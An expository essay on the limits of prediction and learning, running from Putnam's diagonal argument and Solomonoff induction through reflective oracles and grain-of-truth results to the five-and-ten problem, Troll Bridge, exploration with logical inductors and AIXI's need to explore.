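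Suppose player 1 uses a program to predict player 2's next move from the moves so far, and then shows the predicted side. If player 2 runs the same program and shows the opposite side, player 1 loses every round.

For example, the program might predict whichever side player 2 has shown more often, or heads if there is a tie. Player 2's moves then alternate, which a person would soon notice. An improved program could therefore check the last three moves, predict that any alternation will continue, and otherwise use the old rule. Player 2 can run the improved program too:

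| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program predicts | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Player 2 shows | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H |
| Improved program predicts | H | T | H | H | T | T | H | T |
| Player 2 shows | T | H | T | T | H | H | T | H |

Player 2 doesn't need to react to anything during the game, because anyone with the predictor's code could work out all of player 2's moves beforehand. So for every program that always produces a prediction, there is a computable sequence on which all its predictions are wrong.

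Hilary Putnam published this diagonal argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define a numerical "degree of confirmation" that evidence gives to a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be aiming for a universal learning machine and argued that no such machine can exist.

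A year later, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that seemed to provide one. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The method learns every computable sequence, but no program can compute its predictions. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the method as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalisation of Putnam's argument to show that it fails.

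Using randomness to predict helps player 1 a little. Player 2 can still estimate how likely each prediction is and show the less likely side, so player 1 will be right no more than about half the time. But player 1 can be right half the time against any opponent by tossing a coin.

### How complex a good predictor must be

Player 1 might settle for a program that learns all reasonably simple sequences. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, examines how complex such a program must be, even if it has unlimited time and data. A program *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong predictions. The complexity of a sequence, as in Chaitin's theorem, is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

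Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. "Always predict heads" learns any sequence that starts with a million arbitrary moves and continues with heads forever. But no simple predictor can learn *every* sequence up to a high complexity. For any predictor, a slightly longer program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by running the predictor and doing the opposite of each prediction. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with complexity barely above 500 bits. To learn every sequence of complexity up to n, a predictor must have a complexity of at least about n.

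A predictor only slightly more complex than this is enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing moves forever. To predict move k, a predictor with h built in runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced k moves. It then predicts the kth move of one whose earlier moves match the game so far. For large k, only the programs that never stop producing moves produce k of them, so the predictions are eventually always right. But no program can compute h from n. If one could, the predictor would need to contain only n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and it would be too simple to make these predictions.

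Legg also shows that beyond some value of n, a consistent theory can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The proof resembles Chaitin's. If the theory could prove this for a large n, a short program could search its proofs for such a predictor and print it, but no such predictor has a short description. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and programming language.

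Legg expects that work on very general predictors will have to become mainly experimental. This is a reason to explore, in the sense of trying new methods. It comes partly from incompleteness, because beyond the limit an agent can test a more powerful predictor but can't prove how powerful it is.

However, the sequences that require complex predictors also take extremely long to generate. Suppose player 2 follows a fixed program that, from some round on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce move n. One short predictor learns every such sequence. After n rounds, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next move using the first one on its list that fits the moves so far. Any other computable time limit would work in place of 2^n. With the 2^n limit, a single prediction after 50 rounds takes up to about 5 × 10^30 steps. A player facing opponents with limited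 computing time therefore needs more time rather than a more complex program.

### Two learners

If both players try to predict each other, each has to predict the other's predictions. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that two deterministic programs can't both succeed at this in matching pennies. If player 1 were going to show heads, player 2 would foresee it and show tails, but player 1 would foresee that and switch to tails. Two FairBots can settle on cooperation, but no pair of definite moves is stable in matching pennies.

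Game theory's usual answer is that both players should toss a coin. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. But a player who notices that the opponent favours heads has no obvious reason to keep tossing a coin.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that learning can lead to equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out the conditions:

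- The players repeat the same game forever, and each sees every move.
- Each player knows their own payoffs, but not necessarily the other's.
- Each starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the other might be using, and updates it by the rules of probability after every move.
- Each plays a best response, the strategy with the highest expected total payoff given these beliefs. (Later rounds count for less, which keeps the total finite.)
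- Each player's prior contains a grain of truth, which means that it gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using.

The theorem also holds under a slightly weaker version of the last condition, which requires each player's beliefs to give positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening. Under these conditions, play almost certainly comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

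The grain of truth can be very small. Suppose player 1 assigns a probability of one in a million to "player 2 repeats heads, heads, tails" and the rest to "player 2 tosses a coin". Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour. After 20 such rounds the two possibilities are about equally likely, and after 30 the odds are about 1,000 to 1 for the pattern. If player 1 had given the pattern a probability of zero, no number of rounds would have raised it.

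### Why the grain of truth is hard to supply

A rational opponent plays a best response to their own beliefs. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies such that a player who gives every strategy in the class a positive probability also has a best response in the class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that contains a best response to any beliefs about opponents from the class. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Two of these learners therefore converge to an equilibrium in which they either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on. But if we add tit for tat, the best response may lie outside the class.

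The class of all computable strategies has a similar problem. Suppose player 1's beliefs gave positive probability to every computable strategy, and a program could compute those beliefs. Another program could then always show the side that player 1 considers less likely. Player 1 would have to learn to predict this program, because it is computable, but never could. As in Putnam's argument, this contradiction shows that the beliefs are not computable. A best response to them need not be computable either, and player 2 may give an uncomputable response no probability.

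John Nachbar proved a more general impossibility result in 1997. It covers repeated games with two properties. No player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the others do. And the payoff a player can guarantee with one fixed action is lower than the payoff the others can hold that player down to. In matching pennies, a fixed action guarantees nothing, while an opponent who tosses a coin can hold a player down to half a dollar per round. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise the result, no class of strategies for such a game satisfies all four of these conditions:

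- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** if a strategy is in the class, so are simple modifications of it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for each strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the first would take with more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

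A simple case shows how they conflict. Suppose player 1's nearly best response is deterministic. By symmetry, the class contains a strategy for player 2 that always shows the opposite side from player 1. By learnability, player 1 comes to predict this strategy, and a nearly best response would then win almost every round. But player 2 wins every round, so player 1's response wasn't nearly best.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, consider games in which players are uncertain about each other's payoffs and a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, changes each payoff. They show that in some of these games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. In matching pennies, this happens for almost all values of the random amounts.

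Suppose player 1 gets $1.013 instead of $1 for matching on heads. Player 1 is then willing to randomise only if player 2 shows heads with probability 1/2.013, about 49.7 per cent. But player 2 doesn't know about the extra 1.3 cents, and will randomise only if heads and tails give player 2 exactly the same expected payoff. With random payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so rational players always choose a definite side. If one player learned to predict the other's choices, the other would notice and change them. Foster and Young conclude that the players' predicted probabilities are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

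### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the regress of mutual prediction by giving both players a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that program M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if it is greater and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random. These rules apply even when M queries the same oracle.

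A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

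The program can't contradict the oracle by asking repeatedly. Suppose it asks the same question twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. The oracle then has to answer yes about 29 per cent of the time, so that the probability of two independent no answers is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle gives acceptable answers to all such questions at once.

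A player can use the oracle to find out which action has the higher expected payoff. In matching pennies, player 1 asks whether player 2 is more likely to show heads than tails, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Player 2 asks the same about player 1, and shows tails if the answer is yes. If player 1 were more likely to show heads, player 2 would always show tails, and player 1 would then always show tails too, a contradiction. Tails can't be more likely either, for the same reason. So both players show heads exactly half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from coins the players toss.

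Fallenstein and colleagues show that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, one oracle will put both on the left and another will put both on the right, so both drivers have to consult the same oracle.

### A class that contains its own best responses

The players in the last example know the game and each other's programs. Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles for players who have to learn. Their class consists of every strategy that a program can compute with coin tosses and access to the oracle, including all the ordinary computable strategies. If a program has some chance of never choosing a move, the oracle determines how to assign that probability.

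Such a program can also compute the predictions of a learner whose prior covers the entire class. It can then use the oracle to compare the expected payoffs of the possible actions and choose a best response to those predictions. The best response is therefore also in the class, so each learner's prior gives it positive probability.

This class doesn't satisfy Nachbar's purity condition. It contains a strategy that, in each round t, uses the oracle to find which side program number t is more likely to show, and then shows the other side. Every deterministic strategy in the class is program number t for some t, and in round t the two strategies always show different sides. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply to the class either, because the class contains only countably many strategies and games, so payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real amounts. The oracle can then make the expected payoffs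 of heads and tails exactly equal.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one is limit computable. A program can list all possible questions and build up the answers in stages. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k questions a provisional probability that the oracle answers yes, rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether their behavior contradicts the answers. If it can't extend its answers without a contradiction, it revises earlier ones, but it revises each answer only finitely often at any given precision. Even with the oracle's help, a program can't solve the halting problem.

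Wyeth, Leike, Taylor and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly, and they give a solution in their own paper. If the players know the repeated game and their beliefs cover the whole class, their play almost certainly comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, without needing artificial exploration.

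Learning can fail if the players don't know what game they are playing. In an example by Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads and wins only a third of the rounds. Player 2 could win two thirds by always showing tails. But each player's prior makes it very likely that they would never earn anything again if they departed from their usual moves, so neither tries. An oracle that answers questions about programs doesn't help, because the players need to observe what happens when they play differently. Both papers solve this with Thompson sampling, which includes enough random exploration and is discussed in a later section.

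The theorems also require all players to share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Limit computability doesn't help much in a real game either. A player who stops the calculation after a fixed time is following an ordinary program, and an opponent who takes longer can run that program and show the less likely side.

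### Players who predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for players who predict their own actions as well as everything else. Each of a player's hypotheses describes an entire universe, including the player. What a player learns about itself can therefore be evidence about others, for example when several AI systems are copies of the same model. The prior favours universes with short descriptions, which tend to contain similar players, because one description can cover them all.

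This changes what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player thinks the other will make the same move with probability s. With the payoffs in the previous section, the expected payoff is 2s for cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) for defecting, so cooperating is better if s is above 3/4. Against an exact copy, s is 1, and both players cooperate without reading each other's code.

Fallenstein and colleagues' players also use a reflective oracle, but they would defect here because they consider only what their action causes. A player's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so the usual argument for defecting still applies. Meulemans and colleagues argue that ignoring the similarity is a mistake when the player is part of the world it is predicting. They prove that their players come close to an equilibrium in which each responds best to its own beliefs, including those about how similar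 the players are. A player that overestimates the similarity may cooperate with one that defects.

### Playing with limited computation

A player without an oracle can still win half the rounds of matching pennies on average by tossing a coin. This works even against an opponent who has read the player's program, as long as the opponent can't see the coin. A program that generates random-looking numbers from a secret starting number is less secure, because an opponent who learns or guesses the secret can predict every move.

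But a player who only tosses a coin never wins more than half the rounds on average, even against a careless opponent. A short program can do better by recording what the opponent usually shows after each of the eight possible runs of three moves. Against an opponent who repeats heads, heads, tails, it soon wins every round. The player can limit their losses by switching permanently to a coin if their wins ever fall 10 short of half the rounds played. An opponent who runs the same program and shows the opposite of what it predicts wins the first 20 rounds, and after that the player has an even chance in each round. However, this rule may make the player abandon a program that would eventually have learned the opponent's pattern.

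The coin tosses are not exploration, because player 1 sees player 2's move whichever side player 1 shows. Choosing at random keeps player 2 from predicting player 1's move but gives player 1 no extra information. A player's choice can affect what it learns when the opponent's later moves depend on that choice. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who has always cooperated hasn't seen how the other responds to defection. Defecting once would reveal this, but if the other player then defected forever, the first player would lose more than the information was worth.

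## An agent that chooses by proving theorems about its own choice

In matching pennies, player 2 can win every round by running player 1's predictor and doing the opposite. An agent can also do the opposite of what it predicts about itself. Suppose a program must choose tea or coffee, and one of its parts tries to predict its choice. If the program waits for the prediction and then chooses the other drink, the prediction is wrong. So no predictor can be right about every program that contains it and acts on its output.

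### Predicting one's own choice

Lloyd (2013, *A Turing test for free will*) argues that this kind of limit explains why people feel free, even if physics determines everything they do. He models a decider as a program that receives a question and either runs forever or answers yes or no. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can determine for every decider whether it will reach a decision, or what that decision will be.

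Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit of T steps, and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. Running such a decider for T steps shows what it will decide. But any method that correctly predicts every such decider must sometimes take longer than the decider itself, because a decider could run a faster method on itself and give the opposite answer, much as the program Late defeated fast verifiers.

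Lloyd's proof supports the claim that no single method can predict every decider's choice faster than the decider makes it. This is weaker than Lloyd's conclusion that a decider takes longer to simulate its own decision than to make it. If a program counts to a billion and then always chooses tea, anyone who reads its code can predict the choice long before the program makes it. In Lloyd's human example, Lloyd would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos, as Lloyd's wife knew all along.

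An agent may be able to prove what it will choose without simulating itself. In some cases, such a proof leads it to choose badly.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this problem to show what can go wrong when an agent reasons about itself as one more part of the world. Their agent has its own code and the code of its surroundings, which simply pay it whatever it takes. It works as follows:

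1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

The trouble is that in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent doesn't take the 10, then "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the 10, I get a million dollars". Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing".

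1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent then finds a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the 5.
2. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if PA proves P, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the agent and its surroundings, so PA can carry it out.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds this proof and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, although it contains no mistake. PA also proves that the agent gets 10 dollars if it takes the 10. Both that statement and the spurious proof's conclusion are true because the agent never takes the 10. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit extends this argument to agents that eventually stop searching.

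By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate because a proof that they will cooperate leads them to do so. Here, a proof that the 10 is worthless leads the agent to leave it, which makes the proved statement true.

The result depends on how the agent searches. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks at short proofs first and takes whichever bill they show to pay more. It takes the 10, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if we rewrite the surroundings to be harder to analyse without changing how they behave, the proof of the correct amounts becomes longer while the spurious proof hardly grows, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

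Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly how the order matters for one kind of agent. The agent has an oracle that tells it whether PA proves a given statement, which no program can always determine. For each bill, it tests the possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first for which PA proves "if I take this bill, I get that amount". It then takes the bill with the higher recorded amount, or the 10 if they tie.

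Suppose the first amounts the agent tests are $5 for the 5 and $0 for the 10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent would record $0 for the 10 and take the 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, so the agent takes the 5.

Now suppose it tests $10 first for both bills. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent would record $10 as the outcome of taking the 10 and take it, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, there is no such proof, and the agent takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen shows that testing the best possible outcome first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice for agents of this kind.

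### A rule that keeps the choice unprovable

A simpler way to get the same effect is a rule that Vladimir Nesov proposed. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds it into an agent that also has an oracle for what PA proves:

1. If PA proves that I don't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action an amount such that PA proves I get that amount if I take the action.
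3. Take the action with the highest amount.

Slepnev calls step 1 playing chicken with the universe. If PA proved that the agent leaves the 5, or proved that it leaves the 10, the agent would take a bill that PA had proved it leaves, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it proves neither statement. It also can't prove which bill the agent takes, because taking one implies leaving the other.

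This removes the spurious proof. PA proves that the agent gets 10 dollars if it takes the 10. If PA also proved that the agent gets nothing if it takes the 10, PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, which it can't. So in step 2 the agent finds only the correct amounts and takes the 10. We can work this out because we assume that PA is sound, which PA can't prove about itself.

Slepnev's agent also does well in Newcomb's problem, where one box always contains $1,000 and a second contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the second box. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's own code. PA can prove from the code of the surroundings that the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes only the second box and $1,000 if it takes both, so the agent takes only the second box.

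If PA is sound, the agent never uses step 1, so it loses nothing by having the rule. But Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory for an agent to sabotage its self-knowledge, and doubts whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities.

No real agent can be sure that its hardware works, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty does not always make the rule unnecessary. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often still find the spurious proof for the case in which it does. Uncertainty about hardware can also lead to bad comparisons. Suppose a robot always turns left, and believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly because a damaged robot does most things badly, regardless of where the road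 on the right leads.

### Trying every action

An agent can estimate what each action is worth instead of proving it. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. The agent estimates how much it will get given that it takes each bill, then takes the one with the higher estimate. If it is certain that it won't take the 10, the estimate for the 10 is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero.

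Even when the estimate exists, it may be wrong forever. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the 10, and the bets are void if the agent takes the 5. These bets keep the estimate for the 10 low, so the agent takes the 5. The trader then gets its stake back and can bet again the next day.

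The usual remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability regardless of its estimates. Suppose the probability is 1 per cent and the trader has $1,000. Each day the trader sells 100 contracts for 20 cents each. A contract pays $1 if the agent takes the 10 and gets $10, and the trader refunds the 20 cents if the agent takes the 5. A price of 20 cents keeps the estimate for the 10 at $2.

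About one day in 100, the agent explores by taking the 10, and the trader loses 80 cents on each contract, or $80 in all. After 12 such losses, which take about 1,200 days on average, the trader has $40 left and can no longer cover its contracts. If no other trader takes its place, the estimate for the 10 rises towards $10, and the agent takes the 10 whenever it isn't exploring. The agent's average income goes from $5.05 a day to $9.95.

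If the agent had stopped exploring after ten trials of the 10, the trader would have had $200 left and could have kept the estimate down forever. However many trials we choose, some trader could be rich enough to outlast them, so the agent has to keep trying every action indefinitely. A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether the inductor could just treat every action as possible. That would not be enough, because the trader loses money only when the agent takes the 10.

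The agent can explore less and less often, as long as it never stops. If it tries the 10 with probability 1/n on day n, trials become very rare, but their expected number grows without limit. With probability 1/n², the expected total is less than two.

The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could conclude that the 10 pays 10 dollars on exploration days and still expect nothing from it on other days. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This is close to Nesov's rule, with "nearly certain" in place of "provable". *Musings on exploration* (2018) describes this as an explicit exploration step, and finds an implicit one in proof-based decision theory. If a proof-based agent could prove that it doesn't take some action, it could also prove arbitrarily good outcomes for that action,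 and so would take it.

Even this may not guarantee endless trials if feedback is delayed. The argument that the agent keeps exploring relies on a trader that profits by selling overpriced shares in "the agent explores today". *A difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) points out that if exploration becomes rare and the trader waits a long time to learn whether it happened, its debts may grow without limit before it collects its profit.

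### When a trial differs from a choice

Trying an action at random may have different consequences from choosing it deliberately. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. Stealing as a rare random act might pay off, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. An agent whose policy was to steal would never get the job. An agent that judged stealing by its random trials would therefore overestimate how well it pays to steal deliberately.

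Garrabrant gives a similar example in which the agent's income depends on a prediction. Suppose that every day, besides the bill it takes, the agent gets $100 times the inductor's probability that it will take the 5. This bonus is the same whichever bill the agent then takes, and the inductor has no information about whether the agent is about to explore. The 10 therefore looks $5 better in every comparison, and the agent learns to take the 10. With 1 per cent exploration, it ends up earning about $10.95 a day. If it took the 5 on 99 days out of 100, it would earn about $104 a day.

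Slepnev's agent avoids this mistake in Newcomb's problem because its proofs account for how its choice affects the prediction, which a random trial leaves out. Garrabrant observes that a much more powerful predictor would foresee the trials too, so trying the 5 would earn the large reward and trying the 10 would lose it. The mistake therefore arises with predictors about as capable as the agent.

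It also arises in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. If the agent usually cooperates, the opponent doesn't expect its random defections, so they earn more than cooperating would. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to expect this.

Some exploratory actions can't be undone. An agent that tries a fatal action with probability 1 per cent at each decision has about an even chance of being dead by its 69th decision. Exploring less often only delays the problem, since an agent that must try every action infinitely often will eventually try the fatal one. Designers can forbid actions they know to be fatal, and the agent then needs no estimate for them, but this doesn't protect it from unforeseen dangers, which the next section discusses.

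### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, which rests on results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent is penalized for acting on a bad reason. The agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10, but a troll may blow up the bridge, in which case crossing is worth −10.

Suppose first that the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth 10, and that the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA can then reason as follows:

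1. Suppose the agent crosses. It does so because PA proves that crossing is worth 10. PA also proves that the agent crosses, because it proves every true statement about a finished run.
2. PA therefore proves that the bridge stays up, and so that PA is consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

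PA therefore proves "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and the agent wades if PA is consistent. Wading is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, because it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure. Someone who saw the agent cross would be right to infer that PA is inconsistent, but the agent seems wrong to decide what to do by reasoning as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

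We might expect an agent that weighs probabilities to accept the tiny risk and cross. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) considers an agent that explores occasionally and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimated value. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because it is exploring. Crossing safely is now worth 1, staying 0.5 and being blown up 0. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses today, the bridge blows up", and suppose the agent believes whatever PA proves.

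1. Suppose PA proves B. The agent then values crossing at 0, so it crosses only when exploring.
2. Whenever it crosses while exploring, the troll blows up the bridge. So B is true.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

The agent therefore never crosses deliberately, although the bridge would be safe if it did. The size of the risk makes no difference, because the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up. Exploring doesn't correct the mistake either, because the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore.

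A real logical inductor takes time to find proofs, and its prices depend on competing traders. *Passing Troll Bridge* concludes that an inductor whose prices jump to 100 per cent as soon as a proof appears probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard algorithm may too. Once a proof of B appears, a trader can buy any number of shares of B, because it can't lose money on them in any plausible world. Its orders then outweigh the other traders' orders, so the agent believes B, as step 1 requires.

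The post proposes limiting how many shares each trader can buy or sell at a time. A trader that starts with a lot of money could then keep the price of "if I cross, I get across" at about 50.5 cents or more, and the agent would cross. Even a proof of B would not change the agent's estimate, so step 1 would fail and Löb's theorem would no longer give a proof of B. That trader would lose money on the occasional explosion but gain more from the safe crossings.

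One step of this argument remains unproved. The modified algorithm is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders could exploit it with rapidly growing bets. The author claims that it still keeps all the good properties of the original, but calls it "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution not to need exploration steps.

### What the agent is missing

The five-and-ten agent chooses badly because it can prove too much about its own choice. Nesov's rule stops the agent from proving what it will choose, and random exploration stops it from predicting this. The limit on self-knowledge is therefore part of the remedy, and the purpose of exploring is not to overcome it.

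Exploration also lets the inductor-based agent observe what happens when it takes the 10. But the agent already has the code of its surroundings, and a short calculation from that code shows that anyone who takes the 10 gets 10 dollars. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could evaluate its options correctly by considering what other programs would get in its place. It would then ignore its own choice, so no proof about that choice could mislead it, and it would not need to explore.

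An agent that reasons this way might fail to recognise copies of itself. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent has to notice that the predictor is running the agent's code. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that such agents need a theory of counterpossibles, or logically impossible suppositions. "This program takes the 10" is one if the program in fact takes the 5. Their two attempts use graphical models and proof search.

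Demski and Garrabrant observe that people have no such trouble with the two bills. Someone who knows they will take the 10 may think they would take the 5 only if they were blind, but they still know that the 5 is worth less. Nobody has yet explained how to make a formal agent reason this way in general. Until someone does, an agent that reasons about its own choice has a reason to explore, that is, to try actions to learn their effects, even when it knows exactly how its surroundings work.

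## A universal reinforcement learner and its need to explore

The agent in the five-and-ten problem had the code of its environment. A reinforcement learner usually doesn't, and has to find out what its actions do by taking them. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised learner that starts by treating every computable environment as possible and has unlimited computing power. AIXI can still get stuck permanently because it explores too little, so unlimited computing power doesn't remove the need to explore.

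### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method of predicting sequences. Suppose we toss a coin to produce the bits of a program and run the program on a universal machine. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| is the number of bits of p that the machine reads. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One has 10 bits and prints 0 next, and the other has 12 bits and prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the method gives 0 a probability of 0.8.

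Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite the result that if someone who knew the true probabilities would make E errors on average, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus some multiple of √E. For a deterministic sequence, switching to a different universal machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant.

### AIXI

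An environment, here, is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. It may toss coins. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is a weighted average of the expected rewards:

V(π, ν) = expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

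The reward at step t is r_t, and the discount γ_t determines how much that reward counts. With geometric discounting, for example, each reward might count 0.9 times as much as the one before.

AIXI gives each environment the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. It follows the policy with the largest total

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν.

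AIXI updates its weights by the rules of probability after each step. It always chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, so it explores whenever it expects the information to gain it more reward than exploring loses.

### What a program can approximate

Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no program can compute M. A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p has printed x, but it cannot compute how much is still missing. To predict the next symbol y, it needs the ratio M(xy)/M(x). Its estimates of both numbers keep rising during the calculation, so the estimated ratio can go up or down before it settles.

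Leike and Hutter's results, together with those in Leike's thesis, give this scale:

| What we want | Limit computable? |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictions | yes |
| The same, ignoring programs that print only finitely many symbols | no, for some universal machines |
| AIXI | no |
| A policy whose value by AIXI's own estimate is within ε of AIXI's | yes |

The predictions in the second row would require knowing which programs keep printing forever, which is harder than knowing which ones halt.

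AIXI's actions are harder to approximate than its predictions because it must pick the best action, however small the difference in value. If two actions are exactly equal in value, a program's estimates of them may keep switching order, and its choice may never settle. The choice will settle if the program keeps its current action until another looks better by more than ε, but that action may be slightly worse than the best.

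### Fear of the other arm

Suppose AIXI faces two slot machines. The left arm pays 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, and the right arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing. AIXI should end up pulling the right arm, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for some choices of universal machine, AIXI never tries the right arm.

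A "dogmatic prior" makes the agent stick to some fixed policy, here "always pull left". Let Ordinary be the usual mixture of all environments. Let Punisher be an environment that behaves exactly like Ordinary until the agent pulls right, then gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives Punisher ten times the weight of Ordinary, so Punisher has probability 10/11 and Ordinary has probability 1/11.

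- Pulling right is worth nothing if Punisher is true and at most 1 if Ordinary is true, so it is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09.
- Pulling left forever is worth the same under both, and as the agent gains experience its estimate approaches 1/3.

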